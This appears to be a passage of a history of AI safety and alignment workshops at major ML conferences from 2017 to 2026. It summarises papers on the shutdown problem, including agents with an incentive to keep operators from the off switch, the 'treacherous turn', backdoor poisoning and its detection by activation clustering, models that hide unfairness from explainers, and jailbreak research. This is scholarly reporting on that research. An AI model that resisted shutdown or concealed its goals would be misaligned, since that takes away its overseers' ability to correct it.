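El Mhamdi and others extended the shutdown problem to groups of agents, and Hadrien Hendrikx presented their work at the alignment workshop. For example, two driverless cars may each be indifferent to their own interruption, but if the car in front stops, the one behind must stop too, so the second car has an incentive to prevent people from interrupting the first. A solution to Soares and colleagues' single-agent problem, if one were found, would therefore not necessarily be enough for groups.

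These four papers were serious technical work, but the conference had several hundred papers. About 8,000 researchers attended (Montgomery, 2017, *Machine learning and AI for social good*), compared with almost 6,000 in Barcelona. The alignment workshop's poster session lists twelve presenters, three of whom also gave contributed talks. The list may be incomplete, and it counts presenters rather than papers, but it shows no sign of growth from the previous year's 29 papers.

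The better evidence for Krakovna's view is who was willing to discuss the subject, and where. Goodfellow had spoken in Barcelona on adversarial examples in general, and a year later he applied them to the control of advanced agents. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher in robot learning, ended his keynote by asking how to align machines' values with people's, because machines might at some point be smarter than people. The keynote was part of the main conference, so it wasn't limited to people who had chosen to attend a workshop on alignment.

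## 2018 to 2020: workshops with safety in their name

### From Västerås to Honolulu

Machine learning researchers had organized the reliability workshops. Some organizers of the next workshops, which had "safety" in their titles, came from safety engineering, a profession that developed around aircraft, railways and industrial plants. Safety engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, write requirements to prevent each one, and collect evidence that the finished system meets them. They set this out in a safety case, or assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

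Machine learning makes such an argument hard to write. An engineer can state what a train's braking software must do and trace each requirement to particular lines of code. This isn't possible for a program that recognises pedestrians, because its developers define "pedestrian" through thousands of example pictures. Nobody can tell by reading the trained network what it will do with a picture unlike any of them.

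Testing alone can't fill the gap. If a system fails dangerously with probability p in any hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when n = 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that a car has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, its makers need about 3 million hours without one, or 125 days of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars. They have to repeat these tests if they retrain the network.

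Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST and three colleagues invited both professions to a workshop on AI safety engineering, WAISE. It was held in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018, the day before the main programme of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety that dates from 1979. The call for papers, which Faria forwarded to a system safety mailing list (*WAISE 2018*, 2018), lists Roman Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell and Philip Koopman among the members of the steering committee. Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gave the keynote.

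SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) lists 17 papers in six sessions, two of them on automated driving. A few authors considered systems further in the future. Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Yampolskiy, for example, proposed a "psychopathological approach" to the safety of AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each session ended with a debate in which appointed discussants responded to the papers.

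Espinoza was the only one of WAISE's four organisers who went on to found SafeAI at AAAI, which he did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool and José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin joined them later. CSER, the Cambridge centre that had helped to pay for the 2016 reliability workshop in Barcelona, co-organised SafeAI. Fifteen of the 18 topics in SafeAI's call for papers came from WAISE, some word for word. The other three were corrigibility and interruptibility, the safety of AGI, and platforms for evaluating safety. These probably came from the new partners, since Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a SafeAI paper on the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety in the near and long term.

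Espinoza and his partners probably proposed SafeAI before WAISE took place, so WAISE was probably not a trial run for it. AAAI had closed proposals for its 2015 workshops almost eight months ahead. If it kept a similar timetable, they applied around June 2018, while WAISE's organisers were still choosing papers. Four of SafeAI's twelve full papers did have an author who was also on WAISE's programme in Västerås.

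### What the authors wrote about in 2019

The first SafeAI met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. The organisers reported in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* that they received 33 submissions and accepted 12 full papers and 10 short ones for posters. They gave the acceptance rate as 39 per cent, but 12 out of 33 is 36 per cent. They may have also counted a paper that accompanied one of the invited talks, since 13 out of 33 is 39 per cent.

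CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives a total of 22 papers. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* also has 22 entries for the published volume: twelve full papers, nine posters and the invited paper. The table groups them by subject, based mostly on their titles.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and data security | 5 | Poisoned training data; patches that fool object detectors; computing on encrypted data |
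| Alignment and control of advanced AI | 5 | Interruptibility; "end-to-end alignment"; addictive behaviour in learning agents |
| Driving | 4 | Predicting crashes; planning in city traffic |
| Planning and behaviour of present-day agents | 3 | Side effects of simplified models; robots that move among people |
| Requirements and standards | 2 | Assurance of requirements in machine learning; international standards |
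| Explanations and principles | 2 | Counterfactual explanations; links between published AI principles |
| Survey of near-term and long-term safety | 1 | Hernández-Orallo and others |

Driving, attacks and standards account for half the SafeAI papers, and advanced AI for a little under a quarter. Advanced AI had a much smaller share at AIES, which met alongside the same conference in Honolulu and had two papers on alignment and control out of 69. SafeAI's organisers had included AGI in their call for papers and in a session title, so researchers knew that reviewers would take papers on it seriously.

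The invited speakers were just as mixed. Sandeep Neema described an "assured autonomy" programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Francesca Rossi spoke on "ethically bounded AI". Ian Goodfellow spoke about the link between adversarial examples and safety, as he had at the alignment workshop in Long Beach.

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who had been using stories to teach machines values since the Phoenix meeting, turned to the shutdown problem. An agent that learns from reward, but earns none while an operator has control, may learn to keep the operator away from the shutdown button. Riedl and Harrison proposed moving the agent into a simulation whenever someone presses the button. The operator then steers the real machine while the agent keeps collecting simulated reward, so it never learns to associate interruptions with lost reward.

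Their solution has the same aim as Armstrong's utility indifference, but it deceives the agent instead of compensating it for being shut down. It suits an agent that learns only from its own experience of reward. The kind of agent Soares and colleagues had in mind, which can reason about its programmers' plans, might work out that the simulation exists. It would then have a reason to avoid the button if it cared about the real world.

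### Finding poisoned training data

Bryant Chen and seven co-authors at IBM Research won the prize for best paper for a method of detecting backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network's training examples. For example, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker and label them "speed limit". The network learns to read ordinary signs correctly but to treat any sign with a sticker as a speed limit. It passes the usual tests because none of the test pictures has a sticker. The attacker can later make the network misread a real stop sign by putting a sticker on it.

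The method, activation clustering, relies on the fact that the network reaches the same answer in two different ways. It calls a genuine speed-limit sign a speed limit because of the number on it, and a doctored stop sign a speed limit because of the sticker. The difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to an answer. The defender proceeds as follows:

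1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Take the examples of one class at a time, compress their activations to a few dimensions, and split them into two clusters of similar examples.
4. Decide for each class whether one of its clusters is poison.

Step 3 always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so detection depends on step 4. The clusters' relative size is a simple clue. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pictures labelled "speed limit", of which 150 are doctored stop signs. A good split gives clusters of about 850 and 150, while a clean class tends to divide more evenly. But a clean class could split the same way if it contained a distinct minority, such as 150 pictures of electronic speed-limit signs.

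A slower check can distinguish these cases. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the pictures left out. Since this network was not trained on the sticker trick, it should classify most doctored stop signs correctly. In an invented example, it classifies 138 of the 150 pictures as stop signs and only 5 as speed limits, their original label. The ratio of pictures that keep their label to pictures that move to the most common other class is then 5/138, or about 0.04, which strongly suggests poison. If the pictures showed electronic signs, most would keep their label and the ratio would be well above 1.

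Chen and his co-authors tried the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, and reported nearly perfect detection. It doesn't require a trusted set of clean examples, which is very useful for companies that collect data from the internet or buy it. But because the defender must have all the training data, the method can't help someone who downloads a trained network. An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to design poisoned examples that produce the same activations as genuine ones.

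A network with a backdoor behaves well in its developers' tests but badly when an input contains the trigger. This resembles the "treacherous turn" from the shutdown paper in Austin, although here an outside attacker causes the behavior and the network has no plan. The resemblance helps explain why people worried about superintelligence and people worried about traffic signs could find each other's papers useful. Activation clustering would not detect a treacherous turn, because it looks for doctored examples in the training data, and an agent could hide its goals without having been trained on such examples.

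### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and non-profits, gave the invited talk that has a published paper. In "Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment", he argued that systems with great power over people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. Most of the proposals at earlier workshops, including the shutdown button and the quantilizer, had been ways to make a utility function safe.

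He drew on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems about such comparisons. Each takes a few judgements that most people find compelling and shows that no consistent ranking of outcomes can respect all of them. The simplest arguments of this type go back to Derek Parfit. In the invented version below, a life rated 100 is excellent and a life rated 1 is barely worth living.

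| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally. Yet most people think A is better than C. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the opposite view, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one.

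A utility function U gives each population a single number. To respect all three judgements it would need

> U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C)

which together imply U(A) > U(A). Whoever writes the function has to give up one of the judgements. If U is total welfare, C comes out best. If U is average welfare, A comes out best, but the function has other faults. Adding one person in torment, at −100, to population A lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 1,000 people with very good lives at 90 lowers it to 95. A system that maximises the average would therefore rather create the tormented person.

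Eckersley's alternative was to build uncertainty into the objective. A system could have an incomplete ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes, such as A and C, uncompared. Or it could spread its belief over several complete rankings. He showed that the impossibility theorems then become theorems about how uncertain the system has to be. Every complete ranking of A, B and C breaks at least one of the three judgements. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the probabilities that the system assigns to breaking each of them, then

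> v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1

and at least one of the three must be ⅓ or more. With n judgements the corresponding minimum is 1/n. A system that is nearly certain of all the judgements has made a mistake somewhere.

In the off-switch game, a robot that becomes certain of what a person wants loses its incentive to defer. But Eckersley's minimum level of uncertainty does not shrink however much the system observes, because it comes from a conflict among the values themselves. It could give a machine a lasting reason to consult people about the hardest choices, if its designers also make it consult them when it is uncertain.

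The proviso matters, because uncertainty does not settle what to do. Suppose the system gives a probability of ⅓ to each of three rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Judgement it breaks |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | B is better than A |
| B, A, C | C is better than B |
| C, B, A | A is better than C |

Each judgement now has a probability of ⅔. If the system follows the more probable view on each pair, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It would then pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the option it started with, having lost money. It could instead score the options under each ranking and average the scores, but the average is itself a utility function, so it must also violate one of the judgements. Handing the choice to people avoids both results. Their judgements are no more consistent, but a committee can decide one case without committing to a formula for all the others.

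A reader can also reject the premises, as do philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion and so don't see it as an obstacle to a utility function. Few machines will ever choose the size of a population, but Eckersley still thought the problem was practical, and gave medical decision support and autonomous weapons as examples of systems that weigh lives. His argument is most persuasive as a warning to designers who have to combine several goals that cannot be reduced to one another. The theorems alone do not show that a fixed objective would make a simpler system with one limited task go wrong.

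### Side effects in Macao

Espinoza's group started a second workshop, AISafety, at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu et al., 2019) lists eight editors, including Freddy Lecue of the defence and electronics company Thales and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. CSER sponsored the event. The organisers planned to spend the first day on papers and the second on an "AI Safety Landscape", a map of the field's needs, methods and open problems that all its branches could agree on. AISafety's call invited short position papers for the landscape.

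dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists 13 full papers, seven posters and one invited paper, by the safety engineer John McDermid and two co-authors. At least seven of the 21 were about alignment or the control of advanced agents, a larger share than in Honolulu. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had urged researchers in Montreal to turn thought experiments into formal problems, co-wrote two of them. One, with Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, had "AGI Safety" in its title. It used diagrams of cause and effect to compare proposals for safe agents, by showing what an agent can influence and what it has a reason to influence.

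Krakovna had also helped organise SafeML, a workshop on specification, robustness and assurance at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in New Orleans on 6 May 2019.

Legg's other paper, with Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Miljan Martic, discussed the example of the broken vase from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, but had not settled how to measure the change or which baseline, or undisturbed state, to use for comparison.

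For the measure, Krakovna and her co-authors proposed to count the situations that the robot has put out of reach. In a simplified form:

> penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

The sum runs over N possible situations s. R is 1 if the robot could still bring about s from its starting point and 0 if it could not (the full version also accounts for how long this would take). If a room has ten possible arrangements and four include an unbroken vase, a robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach those four, so the penalty is 0.4. A robot that pushes a box aside can push it back, so the penalty is zero. The measure separates irreversible changes from harmless ones without a list of things the robot must not break.

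The choice of baseline raises a subtler problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken. If the designers penalise differences from that outcome, the robot has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The paper's solution is to update the baseline at every step to what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The drawback is that a robot that has accidentally broken something has no incentive to repair it, because the damage has become part of the baseline.

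Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented a related proposal, "Conservative Agency". They gave an agent a set of extra goals in addition to its real task, and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them:

> penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do on extra goal i after the action. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. A robot that picks up a master key to an office building has broken nothing and can put the key down again, so it loses no options and the first measure gives no penalty. But the key makes many other goals easier, so the second measure penalises picking it up. This is useful if the main fear is an agent that gathers power. It also discourages a robot from picking up a key it needs for its work, so the designers must still choose how heavily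 to weight the penalty.

The researchers tested both proposals in small simulated grid worlds, where a program can calculate what remains possible. A real building has too many possible situations to list, so an agent would have to estimate R or Q with a learned model, which could be wrong. Even so, three years after *Concrete Problems* described the difficulties, researchers could run competing solutions on the same small tests and see where each failed.

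### New York, and a workshop that had to wait

SafeAI returned on 7 February 2020 in New York, now with eight chairs, including McDermid and Mallah. Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, report 45 submissions, about a third more than in 2019. The chairs accepted two-thirds of them, 13 as full papers (29 per cent of submissions), two as talks and 15 as posters. WAISE, the safety engineering workshop, had also met again the previous September, in Turku, Finland, under mostly new organisers.

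In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the chairs Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) conceded that anyone could probably criticise any paper that day for missing some important issue. They asked for constructive criticism and said the field "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". To the same end, authors gave short pitches and then discussed their papers and the issues they had in common on a joint panel.

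The five sessions covered attacks, assurance cases, the safety landscape, fairness and bias, and uncertainty in safety-critical systems. There were no longer sessions on driving or on new paradigms and AGI, but at least one full paper in the landscape session still dealt with very capable systems. It treated safety as a matter of degree that depends on a system's generality, its capability and how much control people have over it. Fairness, which had no session in Honolulu, was the subject of a paper on models that learn to hide their unfairness from the methods meant to explain them, a problem close to the older worries about deception.

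The second AISafety workshop was scheduled for 11 and 12 July 2020 in Yokohama, and its call for papers still gave those dates, with a submission deadline of 15 May. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, IJCAI postponed its conference to January 2021. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020) came out on 16 July 2020 and dates the workshop "January, 2021". Authors therefore had citable papers about six months before they could discuss them with an audience. The volume still names Yokohama as the location, but its editors wrote that months before the event, so it does not show that anyone attended in person.

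The proceedings had sessions on attacks, the landscape, "safe and value-aligned learning in decision making", and the testing and monitoring of neural networks. The same eight people organised the next SafeAI, which met online on 8 February 2021, within six weeks of the delayed workshop. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions, one fewer than in New York, and again 13 full papers. The pandemic delayed one meeting and moved another online, but it did not noticeably reduce submissions to SafeAI.

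## 2021 to 2026: which series lasted and what replaced the others

Of the three series that had started at AAAI and IJCAI, only AIES still meets. The last SafeAI workshop on record was in 2023 and the last AISafety workshop in 2024. By then researchers could submit work on alignment to AAAI's main programme, and several organisations were holding their own safety meetings.

### The last SafeAI and AISafety workshops

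SafeAI met for the fifth time in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), reports 48 submissions, of which the programme committee accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. The first three workshops received 33, 45 and 44 submissions, so a shortage of papers is unlikely to explain why the series stopped.

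The workshop opened with a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, featuring Stuart Russell and the Chinese AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu. SafeAI (2023) called it the "main event", but few of the papers were on that subject. Judging by the 28 titles, only two papers are about learning objectives from people, and Russell co-wrote one of them. About ten cover attacks on learning systems and defences against them, and much of the rest cover monitoring, testing and safety cases. The other invited sessions were on driverless regional trains, a French industrial programme on trustworthy AI, and cooperation between AI systems.

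SafeAI is not on AAAI's workshop list for its February 2024 conference in Vancouver (AAAI, 2024), although three workshop numbers on that list have no title. It is also missing from the 49 workshops AAAI (2024) lists for Philadelphia in March 2025. AAAI gave no reason in either list. The organisers may not have proposed a sixth workshop, or the chairs may have rejected it.

AISafety lasted a little longer. It met in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022, according to *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022). The next workshop was a joint event with researchers in safe reinforcement learning, held in Macau on 21 and 22 August 2023, and its proceedings are titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023). In 2024 AISafety met in Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August only. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial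 Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, report only 11 submissions and eight accepted papers, compared with 13 full papers and seven posters at the first AISafety workshop.

The organisers in Jeju had added a question about how to safeguard generative AI and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only one of the four sessions was about generative AI, with one paper on recognising text unlike a model's training data and another on detecting machine-written text. The organisers did not suggest that this would be the last workshop, but AISafety is not among the 34 workshops that IJCAI (2025) lists for the following year. IJCAI gave no reason, though the small number of submissions is a plausible one.

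The two series also relied heavily on the same volunteers. Six of the ten organisers in Jeju, including three of SafeAI's four founders, had worked on SafeAI or AISafety by 2020. Each workshop needed a new proposal, so either series could have ended because nobody had time to write one.

### AIES moves to October

AIES does not have to compete for a place in another conference's programme, which probably helped it to last. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) lists a conference for every year from 2018 to 2025. AIES no longer meets alongside AAAI's main conference. In 2024 it met in San Jose, California, from 21 to 23 October (*Seventh AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2024), eight months after AAAI had met in Vancouver.

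The ninth AIES conference is due to open in Malmö, Sweden, on 12 October 2026. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), describes AI systems as "no longer experimental artifacts" but part of the infrastructure that shapes government, work and social relations. The first AIES opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The change of emphasis fits the earlier growth in papers on fairness and on systems already in use, though authors may still submit work on advanced AI.

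### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The organisers of an online NeurIPS workshop on 9 December 2022 were much more direct about long-term danger than their predecessors had been. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists them as Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Steinhardt had helped to run all three reliability workshops and the alignment workshop in Long Beach, and Krakovna had helped to organise the 2015 symposium in Montreal.

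The workshop had four topics: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Three organisers had used almost the same headings in their 2021 paper with Schulman. ML Safety Newsletter (2022) describes systemic safety as using machine learning to address broader risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), these explanations had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies for reducing them.

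The prizes gave specialists in fields such as image recognition a reason to read the arguments about existential risk. They also rewarded authors for describing a connection between their work and that risk, even though that connection may have had no part in their choice of research. A count of the workshop's papers that discussed existential risk would therefore be a poor measure of how many machine learning researchers were worried about it.

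The organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. This is plausible if the 2015 symposium, which had a panel on human-level AI, does not count as a workshop. The organisers of the 2017 alignment workshop had presented their subject mainly as a problem of incentives and misspecified rewards.

NeurIPS 2022 also hosted a competition to detect trojans, another name for the backdoors that Bryant Chen's team had looked for in its prize-winning SafeAI paper.

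### Alignment in AAAI's main programme

AAAI continued to host workshops on safety after SafeAI disappeared. The 2024 programme included one on responsible language models. The 2025 programme included "AI Governance: Alignment, Morality, and Law", "Post-Singularity Symbiosis: Preparing for a World with Superintelligence", and a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety.

The workshop on datasets and evaluators met on 3 March 2025. MLCommons (2025), an industry body that develops benchmarks for AI, reports that its president, Peter Mattson, spoke there about the need for standard safety tests. Developing such tests is a narrower and more practical aim than mapping the whole field, which AISafety's organisers wanted to do in 2019.

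AAAI made a larger change by opening part of its main programme to this work. By 2024 it had a special track on "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" (AAAI, 2024), and for 2025 it invited papers for a special track on AI alignment. A special track has its own call for papers, but its papers appear in the conference's main proceedings, so they carry more weight than workshop papers.

Authors also go through a longer review. Full papers for the January 2026 conference were due on 1 August, according to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025). Reviewers rejected some papers in a first phase by 12 September, the remaining authors could respond to their reviews in October, and final decisions followed on 8 November. The process took 14 weeks, whereas ICML's suggested timetable for workshops in 2016 allowed two weeks.

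The 66 alignment papers from 2025 fill 586 pages of proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The table groups them roughly by title.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences and values | 19 | Reward models; letting weaker models supervise stronger ones |
| Attacks and defences | 19 | "Jailbreaks" that get round a chatbot's restrictions; poisoned data |
| Verification and guarantees | 7 | Proofs about how a neural network behaves |
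| Theory of agents | 5 | An off-switch game; preferences that leave some options unranked |
| Explanations and interpretability | 4 | Describing a network's parts in words |
| Bias and fairness | 3 | Social bias in code written by language models |
| Other | 9 | Privacy; mathematical reasoning; the spread of AI capabilities |

Twenty of the titles mention language models, but many of the subjects would have been familiar to participants in the earlier workshops. Poisoned data was already a topic at SafeAI in 2019, and Paul Christiano had described learning from human comparisons in Long Beach.

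Russell and five co-authors returned to the off-switch game in "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game". In the 2017 version, a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, because the person knows what the robot's action is worth. This can fail if the person sees less than the robot does. In an invented example, the robot can see that an action is worth 10. The person knows only that actions of this kind are worth 10 four times in ten and −10 otherwise, and doesn't realise that the robot has better information. The person expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and so switches the robot off. Deferring yields 0, when acting would have yielded 10. But a robot that wrongly believes it can see more would reason in the same way, so designers might not want a robot to act on that reasoning.

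Five of the 28 papers at SafeAI 2023 had an author who published in the new alignment track two years later. At SafeAI, for example, Soumyendu Sarkar and his colleagues presented a method of attacking image classifiers with reinforcement learning, and in the track they presented a platform for similar attacks. Xiaowei Huang, one of SafeAI's founders, also had a paper in the track. The overlap shows that the track accepted similar work, but it is too small to show that the track put an end to the workshop.

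AAAI kept the track for its January 2026 conference in Singapore and published at least 96 papers in it (AAAI, 2026). Part of the increase came from the growth of the conference. AAAI reviewed about 23,000 papers for the main technical track, nearly twice as many as the year before (AAAI, 2026).

Authors and reviewers also used the word "alignment" loosely in 2026. Two of that year's papers are about scalable oversight, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016, and another tests language models for deceptive behaviour. But the track also included a benchmark for Chinese essay writing and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look, so not all 96 papers are research on the control of advanced AI.

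### Organisers and presenters who stayed

Several people from the early workshops had prominent roles in the later events.

| Person | Role in 2015–2020 | Role after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* | Panellist and co-author at SafeAI 2023; co-author in AAAI's 2025 alignment track |
| Vincent Conitzer | Grant holder in Phoenix; AIES steering committee | Invited speaker at SafeAI 2023; co-author in AAAI's 2026 alignment track |
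| Richard Mallah | Panellist at NIPS 2015; organiser of the grant holders' session in Phoenix | Co-organiser of SafeAI 2023 and AISafety 2024 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Organiser of the reliability workshops | Co-organiser of the NeurIPS 2022 workshop |
| Toby Walsh | Chair of AAAI's ethics workshops, 2015–2017 | Co-editor of AAAI's 2025 proceedings |

Walsh's later role covered the whole conference, so it reflects his standing in AI generally more than the progress of safety research. Sven Koenig, who co-edited the Phoenix papers, was also an editor of the 2026 proceedings. Russell and Conitzer are stronger evidence of continuity, because both were still presenting work on how machines should respond to what people want.

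The people who kept taking part were mostly university researchers. *Corrigibility*, the shutdown paper from Austin, had four authors, and none of them is on the programmes of SafeAI 2023 or AISafety 2024 or has a paper in the 2025 alignment track.

### Meetings outside the conferences

Researchers also began to meet outside large conferences. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), published on the website of FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit founded in 2022, describes a meeting in Santa Cruz, California, on 24 and 25 October. There, 160 people from universities, companies, governments and non-profits discussed evaluation, robustness, interpretability and governance.

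The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held the workshop "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" in Berkeley as the third major workshop in a semester-long programme on language models. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) gives the aim as keeping "superintelligent language models" safe and aligned with human values. The organisers of the reliability workshops had avoided such language in their summaries, but they were writing for a general machine learning audience.

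Organisers of an independent meeting have more time and can invite policymakers, but most participants will already be interested in safety. A conference workshop can also draw sceptics who are there for other sessions. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun would have been less likely to spend an evening discussing human-level AI in 2015 if it had required a separate trip.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, shortly before an international AI summit in the city. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. The centre is an advocacy group that sent a representative, and its account emphasises speakers who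 wanted governments to act quickly. The timing and the call to action suggest that the organisers wanted to influence governments as well as exchange research results.

Directors from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in Vancouver in 2025, on the sidelines of ICML (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Representatives came from eight countries and the European Commission. The meeting was separate from ICML's programme, but like the early workshop organisers, they probably chose the time and place because many of the researchers they wanted to talk to were already there.

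## How large the workshops were

Organisers kept better records of papers than of attendance. The table covers the main ethics, safety and reliability events at the four conferences between January 2015 and February 2020. It leaves out WAISE and AIES, which were not part of any of these conferences, and the second AISafety workshop, which met in January 2021. "Papers" includes contributed talks at the two events in New York in July 2016 and San Francisco in 2017, whose programmes list talks instead of papers.

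| Event | Organisers' institutions | Submissions | Papers | Planned size or room limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, Austin, 25 January 2015 | New South Wales (chair) | Unrecorded | 14 | Unrecorded |
| NIPS symposium, Montreal, 10 December 2015 | Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | About 1,200 for all symposia |
| AAAI, Phoenix, 13 February 2016 | New South Wales (chair) | Unrecorded | 13 | 25–65 |
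| ICML, New York, 23 June 2016 | Stanford, Oregon State, MIRI, Cambridge | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded |
| IJCAI, New York, 9 July 2016 | Oxford, Leeds | Unrecorded | 11 | Unrecorded |
| NIPS, Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and others | Unrecorded | 29 | Up to 300 in most rooms |
| AAAI, San Francisco, 4 February 2017 | New South Wales (chair), Oxford and others | Unrecorded | 10 | Unrecorded |
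| ICML, Sydney, 11 August 2017 | Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded |
| NIPS, Long Beach, 9 December 2017 | Berkeley, Stanford and others | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded |
| AAAI (SafeAI), Honolulu, 27 January 2019 | CEA LIST, Cambridge, Liverpool, Valencia, Lockheed Martin | 33 | 22 | 25–65 |
| IJCAI (AISafety), Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | CEA LIST, Thales, Future of Life Institute and others | Unrecorded | 20 | Unrecorded |
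| AAAI (SafeAI), New York, 7 February 2020 | CEA LIST, Cambridge, Future of Life Institute and others | 45 | 30 | Unrecorded |

Attendance is not recorded for any of the twelve events, so the last column gives the number of papers, where known, as the nearest substitute. Every event with a known count had between 10 and 30 papers.

Only SafeAI's chairs published the number of submissions. They accepted two-thirds in both years, counting posters, so the number of papers at SafeAI depended mostly on how many people submitted. AAAI's main programme was far more selective. AI Index (2018), an annual collection of statistics on AI, quotes AAAI as saying that, because of limited space, it accepted 1,150 of the 7,095 papers it reviewed for 2019, or 16.2 per cent.

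SafeAI's submissions rose by 36 per cent from 2019 to 2020, the same rate as AAAI's main programme, so the rise does not by itself show that interest in safety was growing faster than the conference. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown* (2025), a study of the growth of AI conferences, gives a figure of 1,559 papers for the main programme in 2020.

### Attendance at the four conferences

The AI Index collected attendance figures from the conferences but plotted most of them on charts without printing exact numbers. A dash in the next table marks a year without a printed figure.

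| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | IJCAI | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Almost 4,000 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | Almost 6,000 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | About 8,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| 2018 | About 9,600 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,000 to 13,500 | About 6,400 | 3,015 | – |
| 2020 | Online | Online | No conference | In person |

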